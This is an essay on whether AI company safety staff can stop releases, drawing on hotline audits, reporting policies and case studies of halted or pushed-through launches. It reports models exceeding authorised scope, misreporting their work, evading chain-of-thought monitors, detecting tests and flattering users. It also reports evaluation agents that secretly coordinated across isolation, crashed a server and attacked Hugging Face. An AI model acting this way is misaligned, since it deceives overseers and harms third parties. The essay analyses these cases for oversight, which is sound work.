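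The benefit may not extend to experienced staff. Raemer and colleagues (2016) gave practising anaesthetists a workshop on speaking up and found that those who attended did no better than a control group. Trainees may learn such habits more easily, or the workshop may have been too short. An AI company that trains its safety staff to object should therefore test whether the training worked.

### Invented concerns sent to corporate hotlines

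An employee who can't persuade a manager needs a way to go around the manager. Large companies usually have an anonymous hotline, partly because American law in effect requires listed companies to have one for accounting complaints. A tip to the hotline of the chemicals company Chemours led to the departure of its chief executive and chief financial officer, according to The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025). But companies seldom publish enough to show whether such a success is typical.

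Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested the hotlines of nearly 250 large American companies by sending each of them four invented concerns: a possible bribe, manipulated accounts, harassment and discrimination. His working paper, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), explains the method. He drew 250 companies at random from 685 large and mid-sized ones, and asked experienced compliance officers to help make the messages sound real. Their main advice was to write less carefully, since real employees' reports are casual. He sent the messages through web forms or by email over two months, in random order, and checked for a reply after about two weeks. He also called the telephone hotlines to find out whether they would take an anonymous report.

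One company in five had at least one of 12 kinds of obstacle to reporting. Some telephone lines were disconnected, some emails bounced, and some web links led to the wrong page. One employee who answered a hotline didn't know it was one. She told the caller it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an "anonymous" report. Another company's anonymous hotline accepted emails only from company accounts. Soltes found that more than 90% of companies used an outside provider for their hotlines, and these companies seem not to have noticed many of the faults.

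When a message got through, about 90% of companies responded within two weeks, which is evidence against the view that hotlines are mostly for show. But replies to the same message varied. In the bribery case, a city councillor with possible influence over the company's planning applications wanted to use its car park for his child's school. Most companies asked for more information, but 46 gave a definite answer, split almost evenly between yes and no. In the accounting case, where someone was holding back invoices, 18% of replies signed by a named person treated the matter as serious, compared with 4% of unsigned ones. Signing may make people take more care, or companies may assign the worrying cases to named staff.

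An organization can also reply to a report without investigating it. Soltes cites an audit manager at the security company ADT, who found more than seven hotline calls over two years about a theft that nobody had properly investigated. By then the theft had cost the company over $100,000, and acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000. Anonymity, which makes it safer to report a problem, can also make the report easier to dismiss. In a study of 84 chief and deputy chief audit executives, participants tended to find anonymous reports less credible and to give them fewer resources, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

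### The channels at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting breaches of its RSP. It released a new version to staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The new version added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible breach.

Under the new version, a formal report goes to the RSO or another leader, while informal outreach does not trigger an investigation. An employee who is unsure of the rules can therefore ask easily, but a nervous manager can also easily keep a serious concern informal, for instance by suggesting that the employee "just ask" first. The company could prevent this by recording every informal question and letting the employee turn it into a formal report without anyone's permission.

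Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) shares responsibility for the final decision. An employee who thinks the RSO was wrong to approve a release therefore needs a way to report the concern to someone else. The board receives quarterly updates, which are frequent enough to reveal a pattern of complaints but too slow for a launch two weeks away, so an urgent report would have to reach the directors separately.

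The policy also provides for periodic tests of the hotline, which few companies seem to promise. Such tests could catch the kind of broken links and dead telephone lines that Soltes found. A basic test would show that a message arrives and that somebody replies. A more demanding one would follow an invented concern through to the investigation and time each stage. Anthropic does not appear to have published any results.

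The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who raise concerns about AI companies, reviewed an earlier version of the policy. It noted that reports went through NAVEX, an outside provider, and that the channel seemed open to research partners and organisations that evaluate models, as well as employees. The reporting site is on the public internet, so people can use it from a personal computer or after leaving the company, unlike the hotline that accepted only company email accounts.

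AIWI also stressed that the policy is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because it covers only suspected breaches of the RSP, and Anthropic's policies on other misconduct were not public. This limit became more important in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped most of its commitments to pause. An employee might now believe that a model is too dangerous to release but, strictly, have no breach to report because the release would break no rule in the RSP.

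OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, is broader. It covers violations of law and company policy in general, offers an anonymous hotline, prohibits retaliation and preserves employees' right to go to regulators. The broader scope helps employees whose concerns fit no safety rule, but a report that a model is deceiving its testers may need a different investigator from a complaint about expenses. Listed companies such as Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, publish general codes of conduct with reporting channels, which have the same drawback.

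In a 2025 campaign called Publish Your Policies, AIWI and its allies asked AI companies to publish their full whistleblowing policies and evidence of how well their systems work, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and the number of retaliation complaints. OpenAI has met the first request and Anthropic has partly met it. Neither appears to publish the figures. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that staff have few concerns or that they don't trust the channel. The share of staff who can find the channel unaided and the time an investigator takes to respond would be more informative.

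Reports to outside authorities are another useful sign. Soltes notes that 83% of the people who reported allegations to the hotline of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, had already raised them inside their companies. If safety staff at an AI company start going to regulators, they have probably already tried the internal channel.

### How far the results apply to a release

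The errors in these experiments were mostly obvious. A label gave the maximum dose, and an aircraft was visibly too low. A safety finding is usually less clear, and a good decision-maker might reasonably reject it. People who stay silent about an obvious error are probably even less likely to object to a debatable one. The even split among Soltes's 46 companies suggests that the outcome may also depend on who happens to receive the report.

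Safety staff also have less personal reason to act than copilots do. A copilot who fails to act may die with the captain, yet about a quarter of United's simulated flights still crashed. A researcher who stays silent about a dangerous model faces little immediate danger, while objecting could damage their career. But safety staff usually have days to act, not seconds. In that time they can check the data and find allies, as Rank and Jacobson's nurses could, though colleagues also have longer to talk them out of objecting.

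The hotline results also need adjusting for time. Soltes counted a reply within two weeks as timely, which is reasonable for a question about invoices. But if a company launches a model ten days after an employee reports a danger, a reply that met that standard could arrive after the release. One company took three weeks to answer his bribery question and apologised for a problem with its mailbox.

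None of these experiments tested whether a powerful person would accept an objection that cost money, because the captains and senior doctors were following a script. The results cover noticing a problem, speaking up and, in the cockpit, taking control.

A company testing its own staff also has far fewer people to work with. If its staff halt the release in three independent staged tests, their true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence limit, because a group that fails that often has a 5% chance of passing three tests in a row. After ten straight passes, the limit falls to 26%. An AI company might need years to run ten good tests, so it can learn more by studying where the concern was delayed or lost detail in each test than by counting passes.

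### When is it acceptable to deceive staff?

Staged tests deceive people who have done nothing wrong. Hofling's nurses had not agreed to take part, and 21 of them learned that they had nearly given a patient an overdose. This can be distressing even when the patient was never in danger. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception in research only if the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative exists. It also bars researchers from deceiving people about anything likely to cause severe emotional distress, and requires them to explain the deception as early as they can.

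An employer has to be more careful than a university, because it can dismiss the people it tests. Staff who fail should face no discipline, and the report should leave out the names of junior employees. Otherwise staff will learn to protect themselves, for instance by reporting every trivial anomaly to their managers. There is a stronger case for naming the chief executive, who holds the power being tested and can agree in advance to unannounced tests as a condition of the job. A board also can't judge whether the chief executive would accept a halt if the report leaves out what they did.

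Planting a fake finding in test results is also easier to defend than sending a false complaint through a whistleblowing channel. A false complaint could damage the reputation of the person it names, so a test should never accuse a real person. It also should not tempt employees to contact a regulator or a journalist, because a company could use the results to identify likely whistleblowers. Frequent fakes would make investigators take real reports less seriously, as they would in drills. If a company adds ten fakes to the ten safety reports it receives in a year, half of the reports are fake. Adding only one lowers the share to 9%, which gives investigators much less reason to doubt the next report.

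Soltes faced several of these problems. His university's ethics board decided that the study did not involve human subjects, because he was writing to companies. This is debatable, since people answered the messages. The university's lawyers worried more about fraudulent misrepresentation, knowingly making a false statement that leads someone to act on it and suffer a loss. He therefore phrased the messages as hypothetical questions, using words such as "suppose", and gave too little detail for a company to start an expensive investigation. He sent no follow-up messages and agreed not to name the companies.

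These precautions limited the harm but also meant he could seldom observe an investigation. An outsider testing an AI company's hotline would face the same trade-off. With the company's written permission, the tester could send a more detailed report and follow it to a decision, but at least one person inside would then know a test was coming. That person should be a director or outside trustee who plays no part in handling reports.

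## Releases that were stopped, delayed or pushed through

Disputes over real launches are the best available evidence of how a company responds to a safety objection when far more is at stake than in a drill.

An outsider can ask five things about each case: who objected, whether the leadership still wanted to proceed, what the company lost by halting, who made the decision, and how the facts became public. A halt tests the power of safety staff only if they asked for it. The Trump administration's request that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6, which Stan reported, tested how the company responds to a government. Safety staff don't need a veto if the leadership already agrees with them, and the size of the loss shows how much the company was willing to give up. How the facts became public matters because a company has more reason to announce a halt than an override.

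### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision later that day (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

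Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its users had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions properly. Beaumont reported that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks. These traits are worse together, because users have little chance to correct a persistent model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did.

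Researchers inside the company objected, and the release stopped. This is better evidence that safety staff can halt a deployment than a written rule would be, because it shows that the people who ran the tests could get their concern to someone with the power to cancel a launch.

It is much less clear that anyone had to overcome resistance. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had talked at a staff meeting earlier in September about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies. The shelving came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and Beaumont described it as the latest step in OpenAI's effort to slow down. Holding back a model of his own gives a chief executive more credibility when he asks rivals to slow down.

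OpenAI may also have lost little by halting the release. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and Siddiqui reported that people were using it so heavily that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. If the shortage of computing power lasted into October, a better model would have brought in fewer new customers than usual. Dropping one version may have wasted little work, too. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary, stated that OpenAI could train version 6.1 largely within a week.

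Public statements attribute the decision to OpenAI as a whole and don't specify whether Jain, Altman or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had the final say. That detail would reveal the most about a veto. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for a seemingly unilateral decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. Someone who trusts OpenAI's current leaders could still accept that argument, because different leaders could have released the same model.

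### Did OpenAI keep the same standard for GPT-6.2 Astra?

A halt has to last until the company has dealt with the problem. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model called Sol, on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed that it had shelved version 6.1. That version had been due in October, so customers waited roughly two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra.

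The halt applied to only one model in the 6.1 generation. On 26 October OpenAI published a safety report on another, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The tests covered, among other things, whether the model respects warnings and whether it deceives users. This is consistent with OpenAI judging each model on its own results.

The results for GPT-6.2 Astra are harder to interpret. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had shelved version 6.1 partly because it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its actions. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also worse than GPT-6 Astra on at least one measure of honest reporting.

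OpenAI may have had good reasons. The two measures may be different, the decline may have been much smaller in version 6.2, and the newer model may have stayed within its authorised scope. Or OpenAI may have lowered its standard as the delay grew longer. Anyone could tell these explanations apart if they had the pass mark and all three models' scores on the two tests that version 6.1 failed.

Mowshowitz is more worried than OpenAI. He thinks that GPT-6 Astra was already badly aligned and that a more capable model with similar scores is therefore a step backwards. OpenAI also found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). A good score is less reassuring if the model is better at hiding bad behaviour.

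### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's latest model so that researchers could strengthen its safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

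Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) doesn't seem to have required either step. Its rules on internal use mostly apply after deployment, and its remaining commitments to delay don't cover weak misuse classifiers.

A voluntary delay shows what the leadership wanted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the industry should slow down and that Anthropic can influence its rivals by example. He also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. CyberScoop reported that he meant the pause to nudge other companies towards a larger halt. His safety staff may have persuaded him, but he doesn't describe a dispute with them, and he had his own reasons to announce a delay.

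He called such delays "costly" without giving a figure. Six weeks is a long time when companies release new models every few weeks, and Anthropic had filed in October to sell shares to the public, so a delay could have unsettled investors. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept some commercial loss for safety, but little evidence of whether the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could force them to accept one.

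The end of the delay could be more informative. The six weeks end on 11 January 2027, but Amodei said the company might wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic could make this a pre-commitment test by publishing, before the new results arrive, the score its classifiers must reach and a promise not to release the model until the RSO signs the release. If the classifiers then fell slightly short while customers were waiting, outsiders would learn whether the release depended on the RSO's signature. Anthropic has already given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access", so an outside evaluator might be able to confirm what happened.

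### Why a halt the leadership wanted says little about a veto

If a chief executive agrees with a safety objection, the release stops whether or not the objector has a veto, so the halt is no evidence either way about whether the objector has one.

An observer usually doesn't know what the chief executive wanted. Suppose that when the leadership wants to proceed despite an objection, safety staff with a real veto stop the release 90% of the time, and staff without one stop it 10% of the time. Suppose also that the release always stops when the leadership agrees with the objection. The table shows how seeing one halt changes an observer's estimate that the veto is real, starting from 50%.

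| Chance that the leadership wanted to proceed | Likelihood ratio of a halt | Belief that the veto is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 54% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 100% | 9.0 | 90% |

Given what Altman and Amodei were saying in public, 20% might be a reasonable guess for both the OpenAI and the Anthropic halts. Each halt should then raise an observer's belief by only about four percentage points.

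The leaders may favour caution because their safety staff convinced them. In that case the staff have what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, even without a veto, and it may prevent more harm than a formal right that nobody dares to use. But this influence depends on the chief executive, and it can disappear when a new one arrives or when the same one faces a more important launch.

An override is easier to interpret because it happens only when the leadership wanted to proceed. On the same figures, its likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11, however often the leadership disagrees with its safety staff. A single override of a clear and serious objection should therefore lower the observer's belief from 50% to 10%. For this reason the cases in which OpenAI went ahead are worth studying closely, although there is no public record in any of them of safety staff formally asking for a halt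 and being overruled.

### GPT-4o and the week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the company had pressed its safety team to complete a new set of tests in about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen. One person, quoted anonymously, said that "we basically failed at the process" and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

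OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days and lacked time to double-check their work. Their first results, based on incomplete data, suggested the model was safe enough. The Journal also reported that a further analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs.

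The Journal's report is less damning in light of the safety report on GPT-4o that OpenAI published in August 2024. OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, and its framework at the time allowed it to release medium-risk models, so more careful testing might have led to the same decision. But OpenAI couldn't have known that in May, and a worse result could have come to light just as late.

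In this case, the leaders didn't have to reject a recommendation to halt, because the tight schedule left the testers too little time to produce one. A company could therefore report truthfully that it had never overruled its safety staff, even if it had given them a week to do a month's work. An outsider can check for this by comparing the time testers asked for with the time they got. If a company planned four weeks of tests and allowed one, the cut is evidence about its priorities even if nobody objected in writing.

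The story came from unnamed employees, who may have been unusually unhappy, and OpenAI had an interest in disputing it. Both sides said the schedule was hard on staff, but they disagreed about whether the testing suffered.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI's next disputed launch was an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry, impulsive or wrong. In May the company published an unusually frank explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

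Before the launch, the update looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of users who got the new version with those of users who got the old one. The New York Times later reported that users who got the new version were also more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. But some expert testers who tried the model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off.

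OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

This is the best-documented case of a leading AI company going ahead despite doubts among its own testers. It isn't a clear test of whether testers could veto a release, because they apparently gave an opinion without asking for a halt. They had worried about the model's tone and style, and none had explicitly identified sycophancy. A manager who trusted good data over a vague impression made a mistake that many careful people would have made.

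The withdrawal shows that OpenAI could identify a faulty release and replace it within days. It did not test a veto by safety staff, because users were complaining in public and the company's reputation was suffering, so commercial and safety interests both favored withdrawal.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch based on human judgement, even if the A/B test looked good. It also said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, let some users try updates early, and announce even small updates.

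The new rules gave testers better grounds to object, but OpenAI's explanation did not name anyone who could insist on an objection. If the testers and the head of product disagreed again, someone above both would presumably still decide. Seventeen months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a capable model, over deception and unauthorised behaviour, which fits the new rules well. If OpenAI published a case in which testers had only a strong impression and prevailed even though the quantitative results supported a launch, that would be stronger evidence that the rules bind the company.

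### The decision to keep testing before the Hugging Face attack

The 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face began during OpenAI's internal tests, so the key decisions were about whether to stop an evaluation. Staff had at least three chances to stop it, according to a chronology that Not For Private Gain compiled from OpenAI's disclosures and its researchers' statements.

In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks, in environments meant to isolate them, were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but the team didn't understand the significance. On 27 June, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The agents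 found another way to communicate and then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The decision on 27 June is easy to criticise in hindsight, but security teams see many odd events and would finish very little if they stopped work for each one. Not For Private Gain still calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable. One OpenAI employee acknowledged that related incidents had "been happening for a while". The company has also said that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations, so the responders judged the danger without one of their main sources of information.

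Restarting on 7 July is harder to defend. By then the agents had brought down a server, and OpenAI had been linking suspicious activity to the evaluation for ten days. Patching a known vulnerability doesn't explain why the agents were looking for vulnerabilities, and they soon found another.

No safety officer is known to have demanded a halt and been overruled, so the incident is little evidence of whether such a demand would have succeeded. The process failed at an earlier step: people noticed the activity and told others, but the staff who assessed it didn't think it was serious enough to stop the evaluation. A veto wouldn't have helped, because they saw no reason to use it. Stopping an internal evaluation also costs far less than cancelling a launch, so lost sales are probably not the main reason the evaluation continued.

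A rule about restarting would have addressed this weakness better than a stronger veto. After agents cause an unexplained failure, a company could keep the evaluation stopped until someone outside the team running it accepts a written explanation of the cause. On 7 July that person would have had to ask what the agents had been doing on the server. The rule would also have created a record that outsiders could use to check whether the SSC knew about the earlier problems. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether it did.

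### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot". On 18 August it set out its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: securing its research environments, expanding chain-of-thought monitoring and advancing alignment research. eWeek reported that OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments, network access and permissions across its research systems. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety during the training pause.

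According to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. That is another $20 million for work that would otherwise need $100 million of computing, and OpenAI has to pay it for as long as the monitors run. A continuing cost of this size is better evidence of commitment than a statement. But the leadership accepted it after a public disaster, when refusing would also have harmed the company, so it is weaker evidence of what safety staff could have obtained in June.

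OpenAI paused its largest training run but had restarted it by 28 August, ten days after the announcement. The company had also classified its forthcoming model, Astra, as having Critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a stop at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI restarted before it had added those safeguards to the framework, and was improvising them "at the moment of need". OpenAI could answer that it had specified safeguards elsewhere, including isolated testing, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection for the model's weights. The dispute is over whether listing safeguards in an announcement satisfies a rule that they should already exist. If an announcement is enough, the same people can choose the safeguards and declare them adequate while a training run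 is waiting. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, within about two weeks of the restart.

### The five cases side by side

| Case | Who objected? | Did the leadership want to proceed? | What did a halt cost? | Who decided? | How do outsiders know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Researchers who tested it | Unclear; Altman favoured a slowdown | Several weeks' delay; no published sum | OpenAI, without naming a person or body | Press report, then confirmation |
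| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | Not stated | Apparently not | At least six weeks; no published sum | Announced by the chief executive | His essay |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Some staff complained about the schedule | Yes | No halt | Leaders set the date | Unnamed employees |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Expert testers, informally | Apparently yes | No halt before launch | OpenAI, without naming a person or body | Users' complaints, then OpenAI's explanation |
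| Hugging Face evaluations, 2026 | Nobody known | Unclear | Up to three days in early July | Responders advised against stopping; not known who approved the restart | Hugging Face's disclosure, then OpenAI's |

The table has no case in which safety staff formally objected, leadership wanted to proceed, and the release was halted. Such a case would be the strongest public evidence of a veto. One may have occurred in private, perhaps in one of the two delays that the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, described in court.

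### Two halts out of how many objections?

Kolter's two delays also don't show how often the company stops a release when someone objects, unless the number of objections is known. Two halts would mean that the company stopped every time if there were two objections, but that it went ahead 90% of the time if there were twenty. A company with either record could say that its safety process had stopped two releases.

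Even when the total number of objections is known, such small numbers leave a lot of doubt about how often the company halts. If it halted after both of two objections, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate runs from about 16% to 100%. If it halted after two of twenty, the interval runs from about 1% to 32%. The longer record is more informative, but both are consistent with a company that halts after one objection in five.

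Engineers may have fixed the problems behind some of the eighteen other objections in time for the planned launch, and safety staff may have withdrawn others after seeing better data. If that accounts for sixteen of them, the leadership overrode only two, and the company looks fairly responsive. If the leadership overrode all eighteen and happened to agree with the two it accepted, safety staff had no veto.

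In about eleven weeks between early September and mid-November 2026, OpenAI launched or published safety reports on at least six models (GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol) and shelved another. Outsiders can therefore tell that it halted one of at least seven models, but they don't know how many of the others drew an objection.

Uneven publicity can distort the record further. Suppose a company has ten halts and ten overrides over several years, and 80% of the halts become public but only 20% of the overrides. Outsiders will see eight halts and two overrides, and will conclude that the company stops 80% of the time instead of 50%. The bias could also run the other way if journalists pursue overrides and ignore routine delays. Outsiders would need a full list of halts and overrides to tell which way the public record is biased.

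### The data a company would have to publish

The company would first need a fixed definition of an objection. A workable one is any written statement, by someone whose job includes safety, that a release should not go ahead on the planned date or terms. Without a definition, managers could reclassify awkward objections as questions or suggestions. For each objection, the company would then publish:

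- the date of the objection and the planned release date;
- the objector's role, and whether the written rules gave that person a veto;
- the type of danger and how severe the objector thought it was;
- what the chief executive or head of product wanted to do, recorded before the final decision;
- who decided, what they decided and why;
- how long any halt lasted and roughly what it cost;
- the relevant test scores before and after, with the pass mark;
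- who agreed to lift the halt.

The company would also need to publish how many models it reviewed, including those for internal use only, and how much testing time staff requested and received for each. Readers could then tell if staff raised few objections because they had too little time to find problems.

What the leadership wanted is the least familiar item to record and the most useful, because it shows whether safety staff overruled the leadership or the two agreed. It is also the easiest to manipulate, since a chief executive who expected to lose a dispute could record a neutral position and later claim to have been persuaded. An outside examiner could compare the official entry with emails and launch plans from before the objection, which would be harder to fake.

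Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private. A detailed description of a weakness could help attackers, and rivals would like to know about delayed products. But most of these reasons weaken once the model is on sale and engineers have fixed the problem. A company could publish each entry six months after the decision, without technical details, and show the full version to an outside examiner sooner.

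A few lines could record a lot, as in this invented entry. On 3 March, the head of testing objects to a launch planned for 20 March because the model hid errors in 9% of trials, above the 4% limit. On 5 March, the chief executive writes that the launch should go ahead with a warning to customers. On 6 March, the board's safety committee orders a halt. Engineers reduce the rate to 3%, and the head of testing agrees in writing to lift the halt. The model launches on 17 April, and the four-week delay costs an estimated $60 million.

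## Resignations and disclosed disputes as evidence

A company has little reason to disclose that it overrode its safety staff, but former employees may do so. Several former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have explained why they left in essays, interviews and testimony under oath. Most complained about something other than a failed attempt to stop a release.

### Three complaints, and the one about a veto

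Someone who leaves over safety may be making any of these complaints:

- **Overruled objection:** safety staff asked the company not to release a model, and it went ahead.
- **Starved safety work:** the company gave its safety staff too little time or computing power.
- **Wrong strategy:** the company should not be building such systems at all, or not at this speed.

Only a complaint about an overruled objection is direct evidence about whether safety staff have a veto, because it describes a decision they tried to change and couldn't. An under-resourced team may still have a veto, although it will find fewer problems to use it on. A company could also have stopped every release its safety staff objected to and still employ someone who thinks its whole strategy is wrong.

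Suppose that over five years, 30% of companies without a real veto would lose someone who publicly describes an overruled objection, compared with 5% of companies with one. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that a company's veto was real should lower that to 14% after hearing a credible account of this kind. If complaints about strategy are equally common at both kinds of company, hearing one should not change the observer's estimate, however alarming the complaint is.

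### Leike and Kokotajlo leave OpenAI

Until May 2024, Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. When he resigned, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

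Leike complained that safety work was short of resources. In 2023 OpenAI had promised his team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker investigation from April 2026 in which four people who worked on or closely with the team put the real figure at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. The percentages may not be comparable, because OpenAI's total was growing, but the gap is large. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Researchers on the team believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for profitable work. OpenAI disputes this.

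If the New Yorker's account is right, OpenAI's leaders publicly made a promise to safety staff and did not keep it when it became expensive. That would be a reason to doubt any informal assurance that safety staff can stop a release, though it is not a case of leaders overriding them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI governance, had left OpenAI a month before Leike. He told Fortune (2024) that the company was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but wasn't ready for the consequences. He also said that staff who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. His main complaint was about strategy, but he also described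 a particular release, the test of GPT-4 in India discussed below.

### Coxon, Benton and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported his view that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) quoted him accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His complaint is about the whole industry's strategy.

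Coxon also said that models now detect when somebody is testing them, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). If a model behaves well because it detects a test, safety staff may have no bad result to show the chief executive, even if they have the authority to stop the release.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR shortly before Coxon left. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He stressed that his complaint wasn't about one particular company, and he didn't describe any release that he or his colleagues had tried to stop.

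David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he argued that OpenAI moved from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's practice of releasing models and then fixing the problems that appear "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

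Robinson complains that safety work got too few resources and that the strategy was flawed. The News International reported that he blames OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. If he is right, giving safety staff a written veto would not solve the problem by itself. Robinson could probably add a lot to the public evidence by saying how much time testers asked for and got before each of the 12 launches.

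### A review board shared by Microsoft and OpenAI

The most detailed public accounts of particular release decisions involve the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. The two companies set up its review process in 2021, before any law required one. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product.

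For each review, staff documented the risks they had found and how they had measured and addressed them. The evidence could include testers' attacks on the model and outside evaluations. Microsoft then separately reviewed the safety of any product it built on the model. Microsoft said the DSB process had covered several frontier models, including GPT-4.

A release formally had to wait for the review, but Microsoft did not say what would happen if one of the companies skipped it.

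### GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, months before GPT-4's public launch, Microsoft tested an early version of the model in its Bing search engine in India without the DSB's approval. Kokotajlo told the New York Times about the test in June 2024 and said he had heard that the board learned of it but did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the test had involved GPT-4. The company later confirmed that it had, according to the Indian news site Madhyamam, which also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test.

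This is the closest thing on public record to an overruled safety objection at a frontier AI company, although it was OpenAI that objected and Microsoft that went ahead. It is unclear how serious the objection was or who at OpenAI made it. A veto over OpenAI's chief executive would not have helped, because Microsoft already had the model. A halt therefore has to bind every partner that holds a copy, and each partner's contract would have to provide for that.

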